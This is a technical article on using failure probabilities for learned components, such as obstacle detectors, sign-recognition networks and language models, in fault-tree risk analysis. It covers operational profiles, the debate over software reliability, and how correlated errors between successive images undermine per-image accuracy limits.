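# Failure Rates for Learned Components in System Risk Analysis

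## How risk analysis uses component failure rates

Probabilistic risk analysis uses the failure probabilities of a complex system's parts to estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Engineers apply it to aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and railways. These systems usually have too few serious accidents to estimate their probability directly, so analysts work out how an accident could happen, find out how often each part involved fails, and combine the figures. Some of these systems now contain a part that engineers trained on data instead of designing its behaviour step by step, such as a neural network that looks for obstacles in camera images. A learned component is such a part together with the processing before and after it. Whether engineers can give it a failure probability in the same sense as a valve depends on what the calculation requires of its inputs.

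The method grew out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early Apollo calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

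### A small fault tree

The main tool is the fault tree, a diagram analysts use to calculate the probability of an unwanted event from the probabilities of component failures. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching events for which probabilities are available. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upward if at least one of the events below it occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

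One of the smallest trees that Stamatelatos and colleagues draw has the form D = A AND (B OR C), and it fits a car with an automatic emergency brake. Let D be a collision with an obstacle in the road. Event A is that the driver does not brake in time, B that the obstacle detector misses the obstacle, and C that the brake computer does not act on a detection. Either B or C disables the automatic brake, and a collision needs that failure together with the driver's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in one encounter with an obstacle A has a probability of 0.01, B of 0.001 and C of 0.0002. Then:

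P(B or C) = 0.001 + 0.0002 − (0.001 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.0012

P(D) = 0.01 × 0.0012 = 0.000012

That is about 12 collisions in a million encounters. Analysts often reach the same figure through minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The two cut sets here are A with B, at 10 in a million, and A with C, at 2 in a million. Adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, but the error is small while the basic probabilities stay below about 0.1. The cut sets also show engineers where to focus, since ten of the twelve collisions involve the detector.

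At the AND gate, P(A and X) always equals P(A) × P(X given A), where X is the failure of the automatic brake. An analyst who uses P(X) instead of P(X given A) assumes that the failures are independent, meaning the brake is no more likely than usual to fail when the driver does. Fog makes that assumption doubtful. If the brake fails in one in ten encounters where the driver has failed, P(D) becomes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is more than 80 times the earlier figure, even though neither the driver nor the brake has become less reliable on average. At the OR gate, adding P(B) and P(C) can overstate the risk but never understate it, however closely B and C are connected.

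*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), which presents a formal logic for fault trees, uses this product to turn component probabilities into probabilities for the states of the whole system. Under aviation guidance, the manufacturer has to demonstrate independence. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular on airliner systems, failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

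### Failure per demand and failure per hour

The figures in the example are probabilities of failure per demand, where a demand is one encounter with an obstacle. This measure suits parts that stand by until needed, such as a relief valve that must open when pressure rises. For parts that run continuously, engineers use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of time, usually per hour. With a constant rate λ, the probability of a failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. In the Space Shuttle data that Stamatelatos and colleagues give, a burst disc has an external leakage rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the probability of a leak over 217.5 hours of exposure is about 0.0055.

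To get from one unit to the other, the analyst needs to know how often demands arise. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an explanation by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the rule:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

If the car meets an obstacle once every 100 hours on a quiet motorway, a rate of 12 collisions per million encounters gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. In a city with two such encounters an hour, it gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, which is 200 times as high even if each city encounter is no harder than a motorway one.

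The definition of a demand matters just as much. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in a thousand images produces 36 errors an hour. Many of those may be harmless, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and the detector may get that one right. The failure rate per encounter therefore differs from the error rate per image, and only the rate per encounter belongs in the tree above.

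Under the IEC text, the conversion also requires adequate independence between the source of the demands and the part that responds to them. Heavy rain that makes cyclists swerve into the road and also blurs the camera would violate this condition.

### Random failures and design faults

These methods were developed for hardware that wears, cracks and burns out. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure results from a fault in the specification, design or manufacture, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. All software failures count as systematic.

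Random failures can be quantified because many identical parts fail at scattered times. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), an industry group's guide, describes the usual model, in which the number of failures per hour stays proportional to the number of parts still working, after early defects have shown up and before parts begin to wear out. The guide calls this a useful approximation and warns that stress in the installed environment can raise or lower a rate by a factor of three. Hardware failure rates are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, but they are based on a population of parts.

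Software faults do not have this scatter, because every copy of the program contains the same fault and fails when the same input arrives. Engineers usually correct a fault once they find it. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that the corrected program is a new item, so the old operating record no longer strictly applies. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but for complex ones it may be impossible to determine all the states or impractical to run all the tests.

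Regulators responded by treating failures and errors differently. For failures, the FAA sets numerical guidelines that tighten with severity, down to the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition. For errors in requirements, design and implementation, it relies on development assurance, a planned programme of work to find and correct them. Each aircraft function or item is assigned a development assurance level, with A the strictest, that sets how rigorous its development must be based on how severe the effects of its failure would be. According to *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide to the aviation software standard from the software-tool company Rapita Systems, errors are handled this way because engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

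The grade is used in place of a number. Airbus objected to a European proposal that did this, arguing that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, replied that for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as Level A.

Outside aviation the common grade is the safety integrity level (SIL), a rank from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously and how strict its development must be. IEC 61508 gives each level two ranges:

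| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand column applies to functions that have to act at most about once a year, so an obstacle detector in daily traffic belongs in the per-hour column. Rail uses the same scale. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that critical functions in railway signalling often have to meet SIL 4, and they relate the figures to random hardware failures. For software, the European rail standard EN 50128 prescribes development techniques for each level instead of a failure rate.

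Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, criticized this arrangement on the System Safety Mailing List (2024). He argued that if analysts specify a software failure rate of zero, software can never count as the cause of a failure, and the zero becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Aviation guidance does not rule out software as a cause, since the FAA tells manufacturers to consider development errors in any safety analysis. But Jones has a point about the arithmetic, because a fault tree with no number for its software yields the same total as one in which the software is perfect.

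The chapter on IEC 61508 makes a different objection, disputing the inference that statistics cannot be applied to systematic failures. A program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but if that input occurs at random, the failures also occur at random.

Convention also affects which events are given a probability. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew or maintenance errors, but Stamatelatos and colleagues list human errors among the events that normally enter a fault tree as a probability per demand. The driver in the example could therefore be given an error probability in a NASA analysis but not in the certification of an airliner.

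### Learned components and their errors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". An object detector finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. A reward model scores the outputs of another AI system, and developers use the scores to train that system or to choose among its outputs. The reward model is usually trained on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better.

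A classifier or detector produces a false negative when it fails to report something that is there, and a false positive when it reports something that is not. Recall is the share of the things present that the component finds. If a test contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 9,990, its recall is 0.999 and its false-negative rate is 0.001, the value of event B in the example. Recall ignores false positives. A detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would have perfect recall, but it would make the car brake for no reason on the motorway, a hazard that needs its own tree. For a reward model, the natural error is scoring the worse of two outputs higher, though people may disagree about which one is worse.

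According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, so designers have to allow for errors. The causes of these errors include gaps in the training data, labeling mistakes, and reliance on accidental cues. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

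These errors also differ from the failure of a burnt-out relay because the network normally keeps running and returns an answer, which is sometimes wrong. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts malfunction and unintended function as failures alongside loss of function, and describes the first two as often more serious. The per-demand measure in IEC 61508 does not suit these errors well, because the standard defines it as average unavailability, roughly the share of time in which a function cannot respond. The chapter on the standard shows that software that is always ready to respond would score zero on this measure even if it failed on some demands. That is a strict reading, since a note in the standard also counts failures that the demand itself causes. For a learned component, the useful quantity is the chance of a wrong response on one demand.

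### Five premises

An engineer who assigns 0.001 to event B and then multiplies relies on five premises. If any of them is false, the arithmetic still produces a total, but it is no longer the probability of a collision.

1. Failure has a definition for this component. Someone has to be able to decide, for any output, whether it counts as a failure. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how to specify formally even that an image contains a car.
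2. Failure has a probability. A network that always gives the same output for the same input contains no chance of its own, so the chance has to come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use.
3. Engineers can estimate that probability. Formal proofs do not yet scale to large networks, which leaves testing, and the rarer the failures, the more tests it takes to see any.
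4. The estimate holds in use. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital can make more errors at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.
5. The figure combines with the figures for other parts. Even if 0.01 is right for the driver and 0.001 for the detector, their product is wrong when the same fog hides the obstacle from both.

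## Whether a deterministic network can have a failure probability

After training, a neural network usually computes a fixed function. If it misses the pedestrian in an image once, it will miss her every time it receives that exact image. The second premise, that failure has a probability, therefore looks doubtful even before any testing.

Software engineers have argued for decades over whether deterministic software can have a failure probability. Thomas (2020) wrote *What do we know about software reliability?* in reply to John Spriggs, an engineer at the British air traffic company NATS. In Spriggs's experience, mentioning software reliability makes at least one person laugh at a conference and at least one person angry at work.

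### The case against a number

The consultant Tudor (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, compared software with an aircraft wing. Stress builds up in a wing, so it can carry the same loads for years and then fail, and engineers can measure a mean time between failures. Software does not wear out. It fails whenever the circumstances that expose a defect arise, and otherwise works. Tudor argued that any calculation of how probable those circumstances are is "somewhat a guess", because nobody knows what the defect is, and anyone who knew would have removed it. Daniels and Tudor (2022) later concluded in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the reliability of a piece of software is either 1 or 0.

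Most of this also applies to networks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a network's errors as systematic once the network is trained and no longer learns. Tudor's remark about unknown defects applies less well, because developers routinely release a network knowing that it gets some of its test images wrong, and they cannot correct those errors one by one as they would correct a faulty line of code.

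Singpurwalla, a statistician, attacked the failure rate on mathematical grounds. Singpurwalla (1995), in *The failure rate of software*, argued that it generally makes no mathematical sense to speak of one, and he called for reliability models with point masses, which are lumps of probability at a single value. The textbook definition of a failure rate shows why lumps cause trouble:

failure rate at time t = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

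Here F(t) is the probability that the item has failed by time t, and f(t) is its density, or how fast F(t) is rising. A program that is certain to crash at midnight on 29 February has a failure rate of zero until that moment and no defined rate at it, because F(t) jumps there and so has no density. This problem affects rates per hour but not probabilities per demand, which need no density over time. Singpurwalla also argued that a failure rate, even where it makes sense, is personal and does not exist outside the engineer's mind, and this argument applies to both measures.

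Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety, objects to the use of such numbers more than to their existence. In *Engineering a Safer World*, which *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses, she argues that "safety is a system property, not a component property". In her account, accidents come from several incidents together and from unintended interactions, and rarely from one failed part. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that account. According to Daniels and Tudor, the flight-control software met its requirements, but those requirements led it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed.

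That software had a failure probability of zero when measured against its requirements. The same could be true of a detector that correctly reports a plastic bag on a motorway, even if the car then brakes hard in front of a lorry. Leveson's objection therefore limits what an analyst can conclude about system risk from a component's failure probability. The probability is an input to a fault tree, and the tree covers only the ways of causing harm that the analyst has listed.

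### Randomness from the inputs

The usual reply, also given in the chapter on IEC 61508, is that the chance comes from the inputs. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, argued in a mailing-list post that nobody can tell in advance when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. Tudor (2015) was responding to that post in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*.

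Dice work the same way. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) imagine a robot hand throwing a die in a closed room. Anyone who records the die's height, speed, orientation and spin at release, along with the movement of the air, can calculate which face will land uppermost. If they know only that these quantities lie within certain ranges, each face has a probability equal to the share of possible throws that lead to it. The physics is the same whatever the ranges are, but every share is close to one sixth when they are wide, and one face may be almost certain when they are narrow.

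Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, turn this reply into a definition with two parts. One is a function that marks each input as correctly or incorrectly handled. It depends on the input and nothing else, which is how they represent the fact that software failures are systematic. The other is the operational profile. Pai writes the same definition for a trained network f:

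P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. Pr(x) is the probability that x is the input on a given demand, and the error indicator 1_f(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Digital images have a finite number of possible values, so a sum is enough, although it has far too many terms to write out. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

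The formula can be pictured as drawing a ball from an urn. Each ball represents an input, with more balls for common inputs than for rare ones, and a ball is black if the network fails on that input. Because the network is deterministic, no ball changes colour, but the colour of the next ball drawn is still uncertain. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter by Ladkin, assessors have used this model successfully for protection-system software in British nuclear power stations.

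### One detector under two profiles

Suppose a detector misses 1% of the objects it meets by day and 10% of those it meets at night. Since the network is deterministic, the daytime figure means that the inputs on which it always fails make up 1% of the daytime probability. A car that has 90% of its encounters by day gets:

P(miss) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019

A car that has half its encounters at night gets:

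P(miss) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.055

The same network fails on 1.9% of demands in one car and 5.5% in the other. Other mixes of day and night give rates from 1% to 10%. Another detector that misses 3% of objects at any hour would be worse for the first car and better for the second, so which detector is more reliable depends on the car's mix of day and night demands.

The failure probability is therefore a joint property of the network, the rule for what counts as a failure, and the operational profile. Ladkin and colleagues make the same point about dice. They write that treating the result of a throw as a physical property of the die is like treating a road accident as a propensity of the cars involved. An engineer who copies 0.019 from a data sheet into a fault tree also assumes the mix of day and night that the figure depends on, even if the data sheet doesn't mention it.

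Ladkin and Littlewood say that the profile in use must be identical to the one behind the failure figure. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a piece of critical software into a maintenance mode, in which its normal function stops working. The operating records contain no such combination. If a new customer's inputs match the records except that this combination occasionally appears, the software will occasionally fail, even though the records contain no sign of such failures.

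The formula allows a slightly weaker condition, because moving from one profile to another can change the failure probability by no more than the amount of probability that moves. Between the two cars, 40 percentage points moved from day to night, and the miss probability rose by 3.6 points. But the smaller the claimed failure probability, the smaller the shift that can invalidate it. Suppose a network fails on one demand in 10,000. If a new kind of object that it always misses starts to appear in one demand in 1,000, and the other demands are as before, its failure probability rises to about 11 in 10,000.

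### Replies from the critics

Tudor did not accept Littlewood's argument. He thought an unpredictable world was merely messy and did not make the execution of software random. He is right about the execution, but the definition does not require it to be random. The formula works with an error indicator that is fixed for each input, as long as the inputs vary.

A network can have a failure probability even if no one knows which inputs cause the failures. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, recalls that computer operators in the 1970s and 1980s knew by rule of thumb how often a reboot would hang, say one time in ten. They could not predict which reboots would hang, but when the proportion changed, they looked for a hardware fault.

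Daniels and Tudor object more specifically that the usual statistics treat software as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with two outcomes in which the chance of failure is the same each time and independent of earlier trials. Most programs have memory, which breaks that assumption. In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a counter on every run. The counter returns to zero after 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. An operator who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day.

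Ladkin replied that neither example follows the rules of the method. An assessor has to define a trial, including the state in which it starts, and show that one trial does not affect the next. Resetting the memory before each run would meet that requirement, but the counter program is not reset. The leap-year program takes the date as an input, so every future date lies outside the profile the operator observed, and no competent assessor would claim confidence about how the program behaves on those dates.

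Ladkin has the stronger argument on whether the probability exists. Left running, the counter program fails once in every 65,536 runs, which is a valid long-run proportion. But its runs are not independent, and assessors need independence to infer the proportion from a limited test. Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument about practice, because the conditions are strict and easy to overlook. Ladkin agrees with them that engineers cannot simply look up a number of failure-free hours in the standard and apply it to their software. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock with no memory.

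A network that classifies one image at a time is more like that interlock than like an operating system, because it keeps nothing from one image to the next. But a learned component that tracks objects across a video has memory. For systems with memory, Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating everything that arrives between two resets as a single input. For an obstacle detector, that input could be one whole encounter with an obstacle.

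Measuring failures over whole encounters also avoids a problem with single frames, where a detector that misses a cyclist in one frame is more likely than usual to miss her in the next. Bishop, a software reliability researcher, gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs on which a program fails tend to lie together in connected regions. When each input resembles the one before, as consecutive video frames do, failures come in runs and the chance of failure is not constant.

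A program can depend on inputs that its developer has overlooked. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A neural network's inputs are easier to list, since they are the pixels, but its profile is difficult to specify because nobody can write down the probability of every image a car will encounter.

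Another criticism is that some environments have no operational profile. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Jensen (2015), who had worked on military systems for decades, objected to Littlewood's claim that probability is the only candidate for a numerical treatment of uncertainty. He argued that software failures in combat are irregular, interdependent and partly caused by an opponent, and that other formalisms suit them better. Littlewood (2015) replied in the same discussion that he found it hard to understand what the numbers in those formalisms mean.

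An opponent who can find an input that defeats a network, and can present it at will, can make the network fail on every demand, whatever its average failure rate in ordinary use. The formula still applies, but the opponent chooses Pr(x), the probability of each input, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use does not predict the rate under attack.

### Which demands, and whose probability

The two cars illustrate an old problem in the philosophy of probability, the choice of reference class. A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the analyst uses. Ladkin's example is a healthy man of 60 about to take two steps forward. On the parapet of a 50-storey building, he will almost certainly die. At a tram stop, his chance of dying depends on how often a tram is too close to brake in time, and on his own lawn, it is the chance of a sudden medical event.

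An encounter with a cyclist at 11 p.m. in the rain belongs to the classes of all encounters, night encounters and wet night encounters, and the detector may have a different miss rate in each. The analyst can keep narrowing the class until it contains one exact input. For a deterministic network, the probability of a miss is then 0 or 1. Daniels and Tudor gave this answer for software in general, and it is correct for a class that narrow. However, it is little use for planning, because nobody knows which exact input will come next.

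The right class depends on the decision. A regulator approving a fleet needs the average over everything the fleet will do, 1.9%. A driver deciding whether to rely on the system tonight needs the night figure, 10%, and would be badly misled by the average.

Singpurwalla's remaining claim is that the number is personal. Statisticians interpret probability in two main ways. Frequentists define it as the proportion of trials that would have a given outcome if the trial were repeated without end, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief. Ladkin and colleagues trace the Bayesian interpretation to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 measured belief by the odds at which a person would bet. They illustrate it with a jar of sweets. The number of orange ones is already fixed, but people who cannot count them can still give sensible odds on it.

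Singpurwalla himself later made room for both. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017), which he co-wrote, proposes to treat reliability as a propensity, an item's tendency to survive, about which each person holds a personal probability. The basis is a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone regards a potentially endless sequence of demands as exchangeable, meaning that the order of successes and failures makes no difference to how probable the sequence is. Then that person's beliefs must have the form

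P(k failures in n demands) = C(n,k) ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dG(p)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n demands, p is an unknown chance of failure, and G describes how the person's belief is spread over the possible values of p.

In the detector example, an engineer may be unsure which job the car will get. If she gives a probability of 0.7 to the first profile and 0.3 to the second, her probability of a miss on the next demand is 0.7 × 0.019 + 0.3 × 0.055, or about 0.030. This figure combines the detector's miss rate under each profile with her opinion about which job the car will get, so it matches neither rate and will change when she learns more.

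She also cannot square it to get the probability of two misses in two demands. Squaring gives about 0.0009, but the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.019² + 0.3 × 0.055², or about 0.0012, because a first miss makes it more likely that the car has the harder job. The same applies to any failure probability that includes uncertainty about the profile, and a fault tree with a single number for the detector does not show this dependence.

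Singpurwalla is partly right. Once people agree on what counts as a failure, the error indicator does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the profile of future use requires judgement, however much data supports it. Two competent engineers can therefore give different failure probabilities for the same network, and they can settle at least part of the difference by finding out where the car will drive.

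### Models that sample their outputs

Many language models do not give the same output for the same input. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program draws one at random. A second source of randomness then joins the first. The definition needs one change, which is to replace the error indicator with q(x), the probability that the model fails on input x:

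P(failure) = Σ q(x) × Pr(x)

For a deterministic network every q(x) is 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The two sources can add up to the same total and still behave very differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. To separate them, they run each task several times and calculate an outcome consistency:

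C = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Two agents can have the same failure rate but benefit differently from a second attempt. Suppose both fail on 10% of tasks. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of tasks and never on the others, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any task, and its consistency approaches (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 over many runs. If each agent tries every task twice and a checker picks out a correct answer when there is one, Agent A still fails on 10% of tasks because its second attempt repeats the first, while Agent B fails on only 1% if its attempts are independent. An engineer who knew only the 10% failure rate could not tell whether a second attempt would help.

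A program that uses sampling can still be deterministic. It usually draws its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Ladkin and colleagues use such generators as their example of software that is deterministic yet unpredictable in practice. If the analyst counts the seed as part of the input, every q(x) becomes 0 or 1 again, and the profile covers pairs of an input and a seed.

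Even without sampling, a network is not always as repeatable as the original objection assumes. Rabanser and colleagues mention floating-point non-determinism. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the network's answer. Ladkin and colleagues add intermittent hardware faults and programs whose results depend on which of two processes finishes first. An engineer who wants to treat q(x) as 0 or 1 for a particular network therefore has to check that its outputs are repeatable, by running the same inputs many times on the hardware it will use in operation.

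## From system safety targets to a network's permitted errors

Developers usually count a network's errors per image, whereas a safety target limits how often a harmful event may happen. A wrong output leads to such an event only if the error is of a harmful kind, it happens at a time when it can cause harm, and the rest of the system doesn't compensate for it. Engineers therefore need to know what the rest of the system does with a network's outputs before they can say how accurate the network has to be.

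### When an error becomes a failure

Pai works through an example from aviation. Airports use No Entry signs to keep taxiing aircraft out of certain areas. In the example, a camera films the scene ahead of the aircraft, and a network checks each image for a No Entry sign. A simple rule confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 successive reports from the network are detections. The system then warns the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning. The network and the rule together make up the learned component, and each approach to a sign is one demand.

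If the network misses the sign in one image, nothing happens as long as it detects the sign in enough of the others. If the component misses the sign altogether, the aircraft enters the forbidden area only if the pilots, who should also be looking out for signs, overlook it too. Enough false detections together cause an unnecessary warning, which an analyst has to treat as a separate event in the fault tree.

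The order of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a network misses the sign in the first four images of each approach, when the sign still looks small, and detects it in the other eight. It misses the sign in a third of all images, but the component confirms every sign. Another network misses the sign in only a tenth of all images, but its misses come in runs of 12, each covering a whole approach. The component then misses one sign in ten. A developer who compared the two networks by their recall per image would choose the second, even though it causes the component to miss more signs.

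### A limit for each image

Pai derives the permitted error rate from safety targets in a 2024 case study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues. A malfunction of the warning counts as a minor failure condition, meaning a slight reduction in safety margins or increase in the crew's work. Guidance for small aircraft allows such a condition a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the component fails to detect. An average flight involves two signs, so halving this figure gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or 2 missed signs in 10,000.

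Pai's fault tree leaves out errors in the conventional software, following recommended practice for aircraft, but it includes the network's errors. He justifies including them with his definition of a network's failure probability, although the same definition would also give the conventional software a failure probability.

The sequence of images is short because the aircraft needs room to stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second, and the component has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so the 12 images are about a tenth of a second apart.

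Since 6 detections confirm a sign, the component misses it when the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses in different images are independent, the binomial formula gives:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12,m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m from 7 to 12

Here m is the number of misses, and C(12,m) is the number of ways to place m misses among 12 images. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The remaining terms bring the total to about 0.00005, or 5 missed signs in 100,000, which is a quarter of what the target allows. The total reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and treats 0.124 as the limit for the true rate.

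A component that may miss only 2 signs in 10,000 can therefore contain a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten. The method is attractive because developers can test for a recall of 0.9 far more easily than for one of 0.9998. But the result is sensitive to p. If the miss rate per image doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula gives 39 missed signs in 10,000, nearly 80 times as many as it gives at 0.1.

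Engineers can also change the confirmation rule. Dmitriev and colleagues required only 5 detections and permitted a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image. They calculated that rate with the Poisson distribution, an approximation for counts of rare events. Pai considers their justification weak. Under the binomial formula, a system with their rule and miss rate misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice his target.

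Requiring fewer detections also makes false warnings more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images without one, and that these errors are independent. A rule that confirmed a sign after one detection would give a false warning in 46% of sequences with no sign. Requiring six detections cuts this to about 1 in 90,000 sequences. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic.

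To find out how many test images the network needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured miss rate and the true one, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The figure is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, and Pai notes that other methods could reduce it if their assumptions hold.

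The images have to be independent, however, and 12 images from one approach are not. Taking one image from each approach would make them independent, but it would require 26,393 approaches. Testing the whole component directly at the same 0.001 level would take about 34,500 independent approaches in a row without a missed sign. Testing single images therefore saves much less work than one might expect from the permitted miss rate of 0.1.

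### Correlation between successive images

The binomial formula has a similar weakness because it assumes independence. The weather, the light, the dirt on the lens and the condition of the sign hardly change in 1.2 seconds, so misses tend to come in runs. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and don't meet this assumption.

The table shows how much this can matter. In every row the network misses the sign in 10% of images on average.

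| Pattern of misses | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 0.00005 |
| Low sun at 2% of signs, with a miss rate of 0.5 per image there | 0.008 |
| All 12 images missed together or none | 0.1 |
| Exactly 7 images missed together or none | 0.17 |

The low-sun case does not require one image to directly affect the next. At 98% of signs, the miss rate is about 0.092 per image, and the component almost always confirms the sign. At the 2% of signs in low sun, the miss rate is 0.5 per image, so the component misses the sign in 7 or more images in 39% of approaches. These signs alone raise the failure probability to 39 times the target. The component would meet the target only if no more than about 4 in 10,000 signs were in low sun.

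A faster camera would not solve this. Suppose the system took 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and confirmed a sign after 12 detections. If misses were independent across images, the probability of missing the sign would fall below 1 in 10 million. In the low-sun case it would stay at about 0.008, because the additional images share the same glare. An engineer using the binomial formula would calculate an improvement of several hundred times when the actual risk had hardly changed.

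The pattern with exactly 7 misses is the worst possible one. At a miss rate of 0.1, an approach averages 1.2 misses, so at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches can have 7 or more. By the same reasoning, to guarantee the target whatever the correlation, the miss rate per image would have to be at most 7 × 0.0002 / 12, or about 0.00012, which is roughly 860 times stricter than 0.1.

Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that he uses the binomial model only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify the component with correlated data, without using the binomial model. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and concludes that requirements based on random errors meet the target by construction and represent "the tolerable worst-case".

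He is right about verification. One of his requirements limits the probability of missing a whole sign to 2 in 10,000, and a component that passes a sound test of this requirement on realistic sequences is good enough, no matter how its misses cluster. The claim about the worst case is wrong. A network that misses every image in some approaches can meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still miss signs 500 times as often as the target allows. The limit is also unnecessary, since the network that misses only the first four images exceeds it but never misses a sign.

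Developers can still use the limit of 0.1 as an early design goal, comparing candidate networks against it before the camera, the confirmation rule and the aircraft are available for testing. But it cannot replace the expensive test on whole approaches, which a limit per image seems to make unnecessary.

Recorded approaches can at least show whether the misses cluster. At a miss rate of 0.1, the number of misses per approach has a variance of 1.08 if misses are independent and about 13 if all 12 images succeed or fail together. In the low-sun case the variance is about 1.5, and a thousand approaches would usually be enough to distinguish this from independence. Engineers should also look at the worst approaches individually, because this modest rise in variance accompanies a 150-fold rise in missed signs.

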